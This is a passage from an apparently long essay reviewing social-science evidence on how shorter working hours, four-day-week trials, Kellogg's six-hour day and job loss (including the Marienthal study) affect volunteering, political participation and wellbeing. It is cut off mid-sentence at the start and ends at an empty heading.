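Costa and Kahn instead link the fall in volunteering and membership to growing wage inequality. Americans volunteered and joined groups less in cities where wages were more unequal. Costa and Kahn estimate that the growth in inequality accounts for 77 percent of the fall in men's volunteering between 1974 and 1989 and half of the fall in women's. When they tested whether inequality was the cause, the results were too imprecise to tell. If they are right, automation that greatly enriched the owners of machines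 could weaken civic life even as free time grew.

### Volunteering and voting now

About 28.3 percent of Americans, or 75.7 million people, volunteered through an organisation in 2023, according to AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service. The rate had fallen by seven percentage points during the Covid-19 pandemic, the largest drop since the survey began, and then recovered by 5.1 points. It remained below its pre-pandemic level (Gamboa, 2026, *Points of Light to unveil new strategy*). The 2023 figures are no longer the latest, because the Census Bureau released the 2025 survey on 1 December 2026 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey*).

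Many people also help their neighbours without going through an organisation. In AmeriCorps' *Volunteering and Civic Life in America* (2024), about half of Americans reported doing so in each survey from 2017 to 2021, and 54 percent did in 2023. This informal help held steady through the pandemic, but organised volunteering fell sharply even though many people were spending more time at home. Charities had closed or could not bring volunteers together safely, so the fall is weak evidence of how people would use an ordinary day off, but it does show how much organised volunteering depends on someone keeping the organisation running.

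The charity Points of Light, which wants to double the number of American volunteers to 150 million by 2035, thinks the main obstacle is connecting willing people with organisations that need them. It has an interest in that diagnosis because making those connections is its business. But the effects of the government's 2025 cuts to AmeriCorps offer some support for it. The cuts eliminated thousands of jobs and, Gamboa reports, left charities scrambling to replace workers and money. Volunteers need someone to recruit, train and schedule them, so free time alone is not enough.

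Unlike joining, voting has increased since the mid-1990s. Putnam forecast in 1995 that by 2010 Americans would join, trust and vote even less than they did then. The political scientist Michael McDonald estimates that about 52 percent of eligible Americans voted in the presidential election of 1996 and about 62 percent in 2008. Turnout reached about 66 percent in 2020, the highest since 1900, and was about 64 percent in 2024. It rose while the civic generation was dying out and American working hours barely changed, which suggests that neither birth year nor free time firmly limits voting.

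In Europe, political participation has not declined overall in the past twenty years, according to *Unemployed people and those residing in rural areas* by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions. Regions with low participation have moved closer to those with higher participation. Eurofound also notes that engagement can rise during crises, even though unemployment lowers turnout.

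### Two theories of paid work and volunteering

Sociologists have two main theories of how paid work affects volunteering. According to *time-constraint theory*, people can volunteer only in the hours their jobs leave free, so shorter hours should mean more volunteering. According to *social-integration theory*, a job also brings people into contact with colleagues, who invite them to join things. On that view, people with no job and people with long hours should both volunteer little, and part-time workers should volunteer most.

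In 1995, the political scientists Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman argued that political activity takes time, money and civic skills, such as the ability to run a meeting or write a persuasive letter. People learn these skills at school, at work, in organisations and in church. Someone who loses a job therefore gains free time but may lose income and a chance to practise these skills.

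*Hours of Paid Work and Volunteering* (2021), by the Danish sociologist Hans-Peter Qvist, reviews several American studies that found the pattern social-integration theory predicts. One found that part-time workers volunteered more than both full-time workers and the unemployed, and that the gap was wider among men than women. Another found that women in part-time jobs volunteered 2.9 hours a month more than women in full-time jobs, but found no such difference among men. A larger study of monthly data from 2003 to 2013 found that unemployed people volunteered less than employed people, but that they volunteered more once the researcher adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

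Most of these studies compare different people at one point in time, which Qvist thinks biases them against time-constraint theory. People who have volunteered before are much more likely to volunteer again, and those who cope well with pressure may take on both long hours and voluntary work. Even a study that followed the same Americans over time gave mixed results. People who lost their jobs were more likely to start volunteering, but those whose hours were cut sharply were more likely to stop.

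Qvist linked a survey of Danes, interviewed in 2004 and again in 2012, to government records of their education, earnings and occupation. He analysed 1,578 people aged 24 to 65, of whom 1,166 had jobs. He adjusted for whether each person had volunteered in 2004, which removed much of the difference between habitual volunteers and everyone else. He estimated separately whether people volunteered and how many hours the volunteers gave.

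Among Danes with jobs, each extra weekly hour of paid work went with about 37 fewer minutes of volunteering a year, with a plausible range of about 15 minutes to an hour. Paid hours had no detectable effect on whether people had volunteered in the past year, but each extra weekly hour reduced the time volunteers gave by nearly two hours a year. Qvist found no sign of the peak in volunteering among part-time workers that social-integration theory predicts.

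The result favours time-constraint theory, but the effect is very small. If a worker cut a normal Danish week of 37 hours to Keynes's 15, the estimate implies about 14 more hours of volunteering a year, a little over 1 percent of the roughly 1,000 hours freed over 46 working weeks. Someone who already volunteers would add about 41 hours, or 4 percent. This extrapolation goes well beyond most of the data, and Qvist warns that his estimates are least certain for people with few paid hours.

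Participants in Qvist's study estimated their volunteering from memory instead of keeping diaries, and more than a third of those interviewed in 2004 did not take part again. Qvist did not observe an outside event that changed people's working hours, so some may have chosen short hours because they wanted to volunteer, which would make the effect of time look larger than it is. The results may not apply to the United States, because Danes volunteer mostly in sport, culture and leisure, while Americans do more through churches and social services.

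Control over when and where people work may affect volunteering as much as the number of hours they work. Danes who could work from home and set their own hours were 10.8 percentage points more likely to have volunteered in the past year than those with fixed hours. Dillenseger and Cresci (2025), in *Rethinking Working Time*, followed 3,009 British employees from 2010 to 2019 and found that they became more likely to volunteer when they worked from home or moved to a reduced-hours arrangement, such as part-time work or a job that stops in the school holidays. Total working hours were only weakly linked to volunteering, and the link disappeared once Dillenseger and Cresci accounted for these arrangements.

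Results from the two panels differ on whether shorter hours bring in new volunteers or lead existing ones to do more. Neither panel provides much support for the idea that jobs are necessary for volunteering, but neither tests it well, because almost everyone in them lived among people who worked. A friend with a job could still invite a retired or unemployed Dane to volunteer. Broad automation could take away the workplace as a meeting place for most people at once.

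### Working hours and politics

*Unequal electoral participation* (Giebler, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that long hours and awkward schedules went with lower turnout in data from 24 European countries. Women who worked more than 45 hours a week, or worked evenings, nights or weekends, were less likely to vote, whether their jobs had high or low status. Among men, long hours were linked to lower turnout only in the lowest-status jobs. The study compares people at one time, so the kinds of people who take such jobs may vote less anyway. Having no job does not necessarily raise turnout either. Azzollini found that people in 26 European countries who had been unemployed for long periods in the past were 9 percent less likely to vote.

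Villegas Santana's *More work, less politics* has better evidence of cause because it studies a 2005 German reform that lengthened the working week for federal employees in the western states but not for other public employees there. Villegas Santana used a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly to compare how political interest changed in the two groups, so that anything affecting both, such as an exciting election, would cancel out. Interest fell among the employees whose hours increased, and almost all of the fall occurred among women. Villegas Santana's explanation is that women usually have less free time, with more interruptions, so an extra demand affects them more.

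The reform increased working hours, and a cut might not raise interest in politics by as much as the increase lowered it. Employees may also have resented the longer hours more than they would a voluntary change. And people can be interested in politics without taking part. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that only the kinds of people who choose jobs with long hours lack time for politics.

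*Opening Hours of Polling Stations and Voter Turnout* examines a natural experiment in the Austrian state of Burgenland, where a reform changed polling hours. A 10 percent increase in opening hours raised turnout by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, from a level already around 80 percent. Longer hours don't give people more free time, but they make it more likely that people are free while the polls are open.

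### Free time and civic life across ages

Comparing mid-career workers with people who have mostly stopped working gives a rough idea of how people might spend a large gain in free time. The table uses the 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Average hours a day, 2025 | Ages 35 to 44 | Ages 65 to 74 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and related activities | 4.83 | 1.14 | -3.69 |
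| Care of household members | 1.23 | 0.13 | -1.10 |
| Leisure and sports | 3.89 | 6.90 | +3.01 |
| Household activities | 1.98 | 2.74 | +0.76 |
| Organisational, civic and religious activities | 0.17 | 0.46 | +0.29 |
| Personal care, including sleep | 9.40 | 9.63 | +0.23 |
| Everything else | 2.50 | 3.02 | +0.52 |

The older group spends nearly five hours a day less on paid work and caring for people at home. About 6 percent of that difference, or 17 minutes a day, goes to organisational, civic and religious activities, compared with three hours for extra leisure. The 17 minutes add up to two hours a week, about as much as the average American aged 15 or over now spends on all such activities. If everyone gained that much, the total time spent on them would roughly double.

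The civic category covers volunteering through an organisation, voting, jury service, town meetings, worship and private prayer. On an average day 5.3 percent of Americans volunteer, and they spend a little over two hours each doing so. Help given directly to people in other households is a separate category. The older group spends ten more minutes a day on it, and some of that time probably goes to grandchildren.

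The age comparison is weak evidence that free time causes civic activity, because the two groups differ in much more than their working hours. Putnam distinguishes *life-cycle effects*, which come with a person's stage of life, from *generational effects*, which stay with people born at a certain time, and a single year's survey cannot separate the two. The people aged 65 to 74 in 2025 were born in the 1950s, too late for Putnam's civic generation but decades before the people now aged 35 to 44. If they have always gone to more meetings and services, some of the 17 minutes is not due to retirement.

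Parents of young children have less time for meetings, but schools and sports clubs also draw them into volunteering. Some older people left work because of poor health, which may also limit their civic activity. The comparison could therefore overstate or understate what a healthy forty-year-old would do with the same free hours.

Comparing weekdays with weekends avoids the problem of age, because the population is the same on both. Americans have more free time at weekends, but they average seven minutes of volunteering a day on weekdays and weekends alike. Religious activity rises from about 5 minutes on weekdays to 16 at weekends. Congregations meet at weekends because most people are free then, and the custom is centuries old. A new day off would have no established custom of this kind, and charities that needed help that day would still have to ask for it.

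## Laws and trials that shortened working hours

It is hard to tell whether shorter hours changed the lives of Danish and British workers who chose them, because those workers may already have had plans for the extra time. Several governments and employers have avoided this problem by cutting hours for large groups at once, whether or not each worker asked. The workers kept their jobs and, in most cases, their monthly pay.

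Such cuts give people more free time without the changes in income, companionship and age that usually come with losing a job or retiring. A clerk whose office stops opening on Saturdays keeps the same job and pay. If her life then changes more than the lives of people the law doesn't cover, the extra time is the most likely cause. Other causes are still possible, because the same pay for fewer hours means a higher hourly wage, and parliaments may shorten the week only when most people already want them to. The national laws also cut actual hours by only one or two a week, though some employers cut them by much more.

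### Japan and South Korea

Until 1988 Japanese employers could schedule 48 hours a week before they owed overtime pay. Parliament lowered the limit to 46 hours that year, to 44 in 1991 and to 40 in 1994, and ended most exemptions for small firms by 1997. South Korea cut its limit from 44 hours to 40, starting in 2004 with workplaces of more than 1,000 people and reaching those with 20 by 2008. Both laws still allowed longer weeks but made the extra hours more expensive. Japanese employers must pay at least 25 percent more for overtime, and Korean employers 25 or 50 percent more.

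Japan and Korea both ran large time-diary surveys before and after the change. *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, 2011) compared the diaries of everyone aged 15 and over, including people without jobs. Market work, which the paper defines to include commuting and studying, fell by 37 minutes a day in each country. About half of that came from changes in the population, such as ageing. Adjusting for age and education reduced the estimated fall to about 18 minutes a day, or two hours a week. The daily fall was largest on Saturdays, when Japanese men worked over an hour less and Korean men nearly two hours less.

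The table shows where the time went, in minutes a day after the same adjustments. Personal care includes sleep and meals.

| Change in minutes a day | Market work | Home production | Personal care | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, everyone (1991 to the average of 1996–2006) | -18 | +1 | +6 | +11 |
| South Korea, everyone (1999 to 2009) | -18 | -12 | +44 | -13 |
| South Korea, men | -32 | +1 | +44 | -13 |
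| South Korea, women | +1 | -30 | +44 | -13 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that people spent the time on leisure in Japan and on personal care in Korea, and hardly any of it on housework. The Japanese result is more convincing. People there spent about 8 of the extra minutes of leisure a day watching television, which left 3 or 4 for hobbies, sport, social life and volunteering combined. This partly supports the passive-leisure scenario, but Japanese leisure was already growing before the reform, so the law may not have caused all of the increase.

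The Korean figures do not support the same conclusion. Personal care rose by 44 minutes, more than twice the fall in market work. It rose as much for women as for men, even though women's market work did not fall. Something other than the shorter week must have caused most of the increase, perhaps a change in habits or in how people filled in the diaries. Lee and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the difference between the two countries, because the surveys classify activities differently.

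In *A Gift of Time* (2012), the same three economists, Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh, tried to isolate the workers whom the laws affected directly. They used the earlier surveys to estimate how likely people of each age, sex and level of education were to work a week between the new limit and the old one, then checked whether groups with more such workers made larger changes in how they spent their time. These groups did so on Saturdays in Japan, where they spent about two-thirds of the freed time on leisure, a quarter on personal care and a tenth on home production. The same groups showed no comparable fall in Saturday work in the decades before and after the reform, which suggests that the law was the cause.

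In Korea this method gives different results from the national averages. Home production took 44 percent of the time that affected workers gained on Saturdays, and leisure took 41 percent. But the estimates also imply that a worker certain to be affected would have worked about 26 fewer hours a week, although the law lowered the weekly limit by only four. Few groups had even a one-in-five chance of being affected, so the 26-hour figure extrapolates far beyond the data. The groups probably also differed in ways unrelated to the law. When Kawaguchi and colleagues fitted a model of people's preferences to the same data, it predicted almost no extra housework in either country. They also found little sign that husbands and wives shared the gain, for example by the husband taking over chores so that both had more free time.

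The shorter week's effect on happiness is also less clear in Korea. Lepinteur (2016), in *The shorter workweek and worker wellbeing*, reports that the three economists later found that life satisfaction rose after the reforms in both countries, most of all among the workers the laws were most likely to have affected. Rudolf, who studied the Korean reform separately, found no significant change in satisfaction with work or life. He attributes this to employers demanding the same output in less time, so that the harder pace cancelled the benefit.

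### Portugal and France

Portugal lowered its standard week from 44 hours to 40 in two steps, in December 1996 and December 1997. France went from 39 hours to 35, in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Both governments said that monthly pay should stay the same. Lepinteur used a European survey that interviewed the same people every year to compare the change in satisfaction among affected workers with the change among similar workers the reforms had not reached. In Portugal, the comparison group already worked 40 hours or fewer. In France, it worked in small firms, which the law did not cover until 2002.

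Actual working hours fell by 1.7 a week in Portugal and 1.1 in France, much less than the legal limits did. Monthly pay did not change noticeably. Satisfaction with leisure rose by 0.13 standard deviations in Portugal and 0.15 in France, and satisfaction with work rose by 0.07 and 0.09. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so these are small effects, but they came from working only an hour or two less a week. In Portugal, where the survey ran long enough to check, the gain was still there about four years after the reform, so people seem not to have got used to it the way they do with many improvements.

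In Portugal, job satisfaction rose among women but not men, and in France it rose mainly among workers in industry and farming. Lepinteur found that it rose only in groups that had become happier with their working conditions as well as their hours. A shorter week therefore does less for workers whose employers make up for the lost hours by speeding up the work. Portuguese men who lived with a partner gained no satisfaction with their leisure either. Lepinteur suggests that more time at home conflicted with their view of themselves as breadwinners.

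The French government passed the 35-hour law mainly to reduce unemployment, reasoning that firms would need more people if each person worked less. But cutting the week from 39 hours to 35 at the same monthly pay makes an hour of work about 11 percent more expensive, which gives firms a reason to hire fewer people or buy machines. France partly offset this by cutting payroll taxes. The labour ministry put the cost of these cuts at €16 billion in 2002 and about €22 billion in later years. With roughly seven million workers on the shorter week, that is €2,300 to €3,100 a year for each of them.

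Officials estimated that the French reform created about 350,000 jobs, but the effect of the shorter week cannot easily be separated from that of the tax cuts. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer used Alsace-Moselle as a comparison. Firms there could count the region's two extra public holidays towards the reduction, so they had to cut hours by less than firms elsewhere, yet employment did not grow any more slowly there. An earlier French cut, from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, seems to have reduced employment. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours were more likely to lose their jobs afterwards than people who already worked slightly less. Some work did move between people inside firms after 2000. Lepinteur found that employees of large firms who had worked under 35 hours added almost an hour a week. But the French evidence gives little support to the hope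 that shorter weeks would share out the remaining work after broad automation.

### Four-day weeks at full pay

Since 2022 the campaign group 4 Day Week Global has organised six-month trials in which companies give their staff an extra day off each week on full pay and ask for the same output. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and their colleagues, mostly from Boston College and University College Dublin, have evaluated the trials. They took no money from the campaign, though Schor sits on its academic board, according to Boston College.

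Their largest study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025, covers 2,896 people at 141 companies in six English-speaking countries, as Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports. Each company had about eight weeks to find ways to save time, such as dropping pointless meetings. Employees answered questions about their wellbeing two weeks before the change and six months into it. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved.

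The comparison group was 285 employees at 12 companies that had shown interest in a trial but not gone ahead. In an interview with Cara in *New Study Bolsters Public Health Case for a Four-Day Work Week*, Fan says that none of the four measures changed in this group. Among people in the trial, the improvements were clearest for those whose week had shortened by eight hours or more. Fan attributes much of the improvement to better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense of being able to do the job well.

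Autonomy's *The UK's four-day week pilot* covers a British trial at 61 companies with about 2,900 staff. The average week fell by only four hours, from 38 to 34, because some people still worked on their day off and some firms cut less than a full day. On a scale from 0 to 10, life satisfaction rose from 6.7 to 7.6 and satisfaction with free time from 5.3 to 7.5. Among those who preferred four days, 46 percent said they would accept five in their next job for a pay rise of up to 25 percent, which is what the extra day would bring at their present daily rate. Most of the others wanted more than that, and 15 percent said no amount would be enough. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many people value a third free day each week more than a day's pay. This weakens the idea that long weeks simply reflect what workers want.

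Employees made room for some of the day off by working faster. In Britain 62 percent of employees said they were doing so, and in the first trials just over half did. Stress still fell, which fits the idea that a day's rest can make up for harder work on the other four. But the faster pace makes the trials a limited guide to broad automation, where machines would save the time.

### What people did with the day off

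The most complete figures on time use come from the evaluation of the first trials, which covers 33 companies with 903 employees, most of them in the United States and Ireland. *Submission to the Measuring What Matters Statement*, by the campaigners Shaw and McMahon (2023), reproduces the evaluation in full. Halfway through the trials, 586 people wrote down what they had done between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. on their most recent day off.

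| Activity | Hours on the day off |
|---|---|
| Leisure | 4.9 |
| Housework and caring | 3.5 |
| Personal care | 2.6 |
| Main job | 1.0 |
| Travel | 0.4 |
| Education | 0.2 |
| Other paid work | 0.1 |
| Volunteering | 0.1 |
| Other | 2.2 |

People spent three and a half hours of the new day off on housework and caring, but the weekly total for these tasks did not change. They had apparently moved chores there from their evenings and weekends, so some of the extra leisure came on other days. Few used the time to earn more. About a quarter of employees had a second job both before and after the trial.

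Over the whole week, volunteering rose from 1.54 to 1.68 hours, or about nine minutes, while hobbies gained 25 minutes and exercise 24. Nine minutes a week comes to about seven hours over a working year, close to the roughly five hours that Qvist's Danish estimate would predict for someone whose week shrank by eight hours. Both are a tiny share of the time released. These results have no comparison group, and the trials started in February and April and ended in summer or autumn, so part of the change may be seasonal. Schor and colleagues think the true increase is larger, because the survey recorded hours in broad bands that hide small changes. But a person who crosses from one band to the next is counted as having changed by a whole band, so the survey could also overstate the increase.

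Before the trial, 63 percent of employees said they would like to spend more time volunteering, and 57 percent still did after six months with an extra day off. In Britain the share fell from 61 to 52 percent. The share wanting more time for hobbies fell much further, from 84 to 60 percent in the first trials. People with more time evidently gave hobbies priority over volunteering. Some may have said they wanted to volunteer because it sounded good. Others may have lacked an organisation that needed them on a Friday, the day chosen by most companies that shared a day off.

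These trials are the best direct evidence on the civic-renewal scenario, and they suggest that an extra day off may not be enough to revive civic life. But they lasted only six months and covered single companies in towns where almost everyone else was still at work, so clubs and charities had no reason to reorganise around a few hundred people with a free Friday.

### Companies that volunteered

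Companies volunteered for the four-day trials, and those that did may have had happier staff, better managers or more wasted time to cut than others. They could also drop out if things looked bad. Of the 70 that signed up in Britain, nine never started, two of them because they had decided shorter hours did not suit them. Employees also chose whether to answer the surveys. Autonomy reports that 77 percent of those who received the first survey completed it, and 70 percent of that group completed the last, so the results describe a little over half of those asked. People who wanted to keep their day off also had a reason to give encouraging answers.

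The researchers' reply is partly convincing. The improvement did not appear at the companies that stayed on five days, and it was still there a year after the trials began, when any excitement should have faded. More than 90 percent of companies kept the shorter week. But the comparison companies were all in the United States and leaned towards non-profits and social services, according to New Atlas, and whatever made them pull out could also have affected how their staff felt. The sample was about 65 percent women and mostly graduates (Dolan, 2025, *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*). Schor told Cara that the shorter week would be harder for manufacturers facing foreign competition and for firms that have already trimmed their processes. Fan and colleagues themselves call for randomised studies.

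Researchers in Sweden had already run a randomized trial in the mid-2000s. They assigned 33 public-sector workplaces either to carry on as usual or to cut full-time employees' hours by a quarter for 18 months at full pay. Helena Schiller and colleagues found that employees on shorter hours slept better, felt less stress, and logged less total work, paid and unpaid, and more free time. Random assignment answers the objection about volunteers for wellbeing, at least among Swedish public employees. The state paid for the cut, so the trial does not show that a private firm could afford it.

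### Kellogg's six-hour day

All of these experiments are recent or short, but some people at the Kellogg's cereal factory in Battle Creek, Michigan, worked six-hour days for most of their careers. In *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day* (1996), the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt reconstructed what happened from company records, government surveys and interviews with former workers.

On 1 December 1930, as the Depression deepened, W. K. Kellogg replaced three eight-hour shifts at his factory with four six-hour ones so that it could employ about 300 more people. He raised hourly pay by 12.5 percent, but unlike the later reforms, the change still reduced workers' daily pay at first, by about a sixth. By 1935 Kellogg was saying that output per hour had risen enough for the company to pay as much for six hours as it had for eight.

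The federal Women's Bureau interviewed women at the factory in 1932 and found that most preferred the shorter day. The workers Hunnicutt met decades later remembered gardening, canning food, hunting, playing softball, visiting relatives and neighbours, and taking part in clubs and churches. Their memories come closer to the civic-renewal scenario than anything in the four-day trials, possibly because much of the town kept the same hours, so people had company in the afternoon. But these are old people's recollections of their youth, gathered by a historian who admired the experiment. Battle Creek also had no comparison town, and American clubs grew strongly after 1945 in any case.

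The factory went back to eight hours during the Second World War, when labour was scarce. After the war, large majorities of both men and women voted to return to six, but support later fell. New managers preferred fewer workers on longer shifts, partly because the company now paid for each employee's pension and health insurance, and they offered better pay for eight-hour shifts. From 1957 each department could vote for itself, and most of the men's departments chose eight. Many of these men wanted the money. Some also told Hunnicutt that the short day had come to seem unmanly, or that they would not have known what to do with the extra time at home.

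Several hundred people, most of them women, kept the six-hour day for almost three more decades. Many had housework to do and children to look after, which may be why they valued the two extra hours off more than the men did. They gave up the six-hour day in February 1985, after the company threatened to move their work elsewhere.

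## People who lost their work

Workers on Kellogg's six-hour day gained free time and kept their jobs. In Marienthal, an Austrian village about twenty miles from Vienna, a textile factory shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Two years later, only one family in five had a member with regular work. *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, records how the villagers spent their time. What it describes is close to the idleness scenario, and psychologists have argued ever since about whether the cause was the loss of work or the loss of money.

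### Marienthal after the factory closed

One researcher lived in the village for six weeks from December 1931, and others kept visiting until May. The team compiled a file on each of the 478 families, wrote down 62 life histories, and collected records from the library, the shops and the clubs. To avoid being only onlookers, they also handed out second-hand clothes, held free medical consultations and taught a course in pattern design. This earned them the villagers' trust, though it may also have encouraged families to stress their need.

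People borrowed fewer books after losing their work, though they had more time to read. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had dropped its borrowing charge and taken over another village's collection. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, despite a discount for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27 percent, even though it cost two and a half times as much.

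Clubs cut their fees to a token amount and still lost members. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local membership, the nationalist athletic club about half and the glee club 62 percent, partly because the factory's office staff had moved away. Some of these losses may predate the closure, since the factory was still running in 1927 and 1928. Organisations that offered something practical did better. The cycling club, which helped members insure the bicycles they needed to look for work, kept its numbers, and a cremation society grew by 19 percent. Election turnout stayed above 90 percent, but Austrian law required people to vote.

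Political quarrels became milder, which Jahoda and colleagues contrasted with events in Germany at the time, but personal quarrels became worse. Anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the 28 were unfounded. Yet villagers also fed the children of families who had run out of food.

Late in their stay, the researchers noticed how slowly the men walked, and timed people from a hidden window. Of 68 men on the main street, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. Among those who kept going, just over half the men walked at two miles an hour, and most of the women walked at three. The women still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

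The study has no comparison village, and about sixty people, most of them under forty and probably among the most energetic, had already emigrated. Lazarsfeld later admitted that the sampling was poor and that he and his colleagues had sorted families into types by intuition. Some of the village's social life recovered after the first shock. The theatre club staged four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930.

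### How people without work spend the day

Eighty villagers filled in an early time diary, accounting for one day hour by hour. The men found this difficult. One wrote only "In the meantime midday comes around" for the hour from ten to eleven, and listed a walk home of about 300 yards as taking another whole hour. The researchers therefore classified each half-day, rather than each hour, by its main activity.

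| Main activity of unemployed men in Marienthal | Mornings (%) | Afternoons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting at home, walking or standing about | 35 | 41 |
| Small chores, otherwise inactive | 31 | 21 |
| Workmen's club (cards, chess, talk) | 14 | 16 |
| Larger household jobs, such as chopping wood | 12 | 15 |
| Looking after children | 6 | 5 |
| Radio, handicrafts and other activities | 2 | 2 |

The men were awake for about 13 hours a day and the women for about 14 and a half. The researchers collected most of this material in winter, and the men stayed in bed for eleven hours partly to save fuel. Housework or washing filled 85 percent of the women's mornings and half of their afternoons. The men had far more free time but did little of this work.

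In the American time diaries, men without jobs also gained a lot of leisure after 1965, and young men later shifted much of their leisure to games and computers. People in Marienthal had no comparable entertainment, and one family had sold its radio.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews European surveys and reports that losing a job today does not necessarily reduce contact with friends and family, and that in some countries the unemployed are more likely than others to be very sociable. They mix largely with other people who have no work, though. When they withdraw from clubs and outings, lack of money seems to be the main reason. In Marienthal, people also left clubs that cost almost nothing, which suggests that money is not the only reason. Neither the surveys nor Marienthal gives much support to the civic-renewal scenario when the free time is unwanted.

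### Lost structure or lost money

Jahoda later developed a theory from what she had seen. She argued that people take a job for the pay, but that it also gives them a timetable, contact with people outside the family, status, regular activity and a purpose they share with others. These are the *latent benefits of work*. Hobbies and volunteering can supply some of them, but she thought they seldom supply enough, because people tend to drift when nobody sets them a goal.

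The psychologist David Fryer replied that the main damage comes from poverty. People want to plan and direct their own lives, and they can't do that if they cannot pay next month's rent. The disagreement matters for any proposal to replace wages with a basic income, because a generous and secure income would remove most of the harm if Fryer is right but leave much of it in place if Jahoda is.

The evidence from Marienthal gave each of them some support. Families there lived on about a quarter of their former wages. Jahoda and colleagues found that families who still made plans had 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as part of an adult), those who were resigned had 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic 19. Small differences in income went with large differences in outlook, as Fryer would expect. But many women said they missed the factory for more than its wages, and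 one said that, stuck at home, "one isn't really alive". They missed it even though they used to do their housework late at night after an eight-hour shift.

Psychologists have since tested the two theories with questionnaires. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies. The table's first column gives the gap in each benefit between employed and unemployed people, in standard deviations. The second shows how many standard deviations better people's mental health is when they have one standard deviation more of that benefit and the same amount of the other five.

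| Benefit of work | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough breakdown of the harm. Together the six benefits predict that unemployed people's mental health will be about 0.45 standard deviations worse. Money accounts for a little under a third of that and status for about a quarter, while contact and activity hardly matter. These are correlations between people's own answers, so they may overstate the harm, because a depressed person may describe the same day as emptier and the same income as more of a strain.

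Retired people complicate Jahoda's theory. In the same meta-analysis, they report about as few latent benefits as the unemployed, yet people who chose to retire are mostly content. They have much more money and status than the unemployed, and having both apparently makes an empty timetable bearable.

Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, combined 90 sources covering nearly 70,000 people and also concluded that both theories are needed. Money and the latent benefits other than regular activity accounted for the whole link between unemployment and psychological distress, but only part of the link with life satisfaction, so unemployed people are dissatisfied for some further reason.

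### What job loss does to health

Comparing people with and without jobs can mislead, because poor mental health also makes people more likely to lose a job and less likely to find one. A 2009 meta-analysis by Paul and Moser, summarised in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022), found that unemployed people were 0.54 standard deviations more distressed than employed people. In studies that followed the same people as they lost their jobs, distress rose by only 0.19 standard deviations. Some of the gap between these figures probably reflects who becomes unemployed, and some may arise because researchers interviewed people soon after they lost their jobs.

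Gedikli and colleagues combined 29 studies that followed people over time in rich countries. Unemployment lowered both mental health and life satisfaction, more for men than for women, and the effect grew the longer people were out of work. They also found that poor wellbeing led to unemployment, which can trap people in a cycle.

Factory closures are a better test because healthy workers lose their jobs along with sick ones. In *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization*, Browning and Heinesen (2012) used records that covered everyone in Denmark from 1980 to 2006 and linked workers to their workplaces. They compared steadily employed men whose plant closed with otherwise similar men. Chan and colleagues report that the men who lost their jobs were 79 percent more likely to die that year, and that their risk was still 11 percent higher after twenty years. Deaths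 from circulatory disease, suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol and mental illness all rose.

Few men of working age die in any one year, so a 79 percent rise means few extra deaths. *In Sickness and in Health* (2020), which also uses administrative records, estimates 27 extra deaths within five years for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, and 115 within two decades. Two-fifths of these deaths were among the men's partners. A Dutch study of sudden firm closures, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015), found a larger effect among older men, with 60 extra deaths per 10,000 within five years. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) found higher death rates among men in Pennsylvania who lost jobs in the 1970s and 1980s.

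An earlier Danish study, *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes*, found no increase in hospital stays for stress-related disease. However, its sample was a tenth of the male population, and severe illness and death are rare enough that it could have missed an effect.

Denmark has a generous welfare state, so the extra deaths there are hard to attribute to poverty alone. But money still matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which depression rose almost four times as much after plant closures among American workers as among European ones. American workers with savings coped better, while wealth made no difference in Europe. Europeans' different attitudes to work could explain part of these differences, but comparisons within the United States show that more generous unemployment benefits weaken the link between unemployment and suicide.

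### Why mood can hold up while satisfaction falls

Some studies find that unemployed people feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs, even though they are much less satisfied with their lives. This can happen because more pleasant activities replace work, which is fairly unpleasant. Economists call this a *time-composition effect*. Suppose a man rates his eight working hours at 5 out of 10 and his eight free hours at 7, an average of 6. After he loses his job, he enjoys his free time less and rates it at 6, but he now has sixteen hours of it, so his average is still 6.

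People answering a question about life satisfaction compare their lives with what they think a life should be, so a man who believes he ought to be supporting a family may report low satisfaction even after a pleasant day. Similarly, men in Marienthal who had stopped making any plans could still spend an evening at the workmen's club telling tall stories and laughing. In the passive-leisure scenario, surveys that measured only whether people enjoy their screens would miss this kind of loss.

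### Social norms

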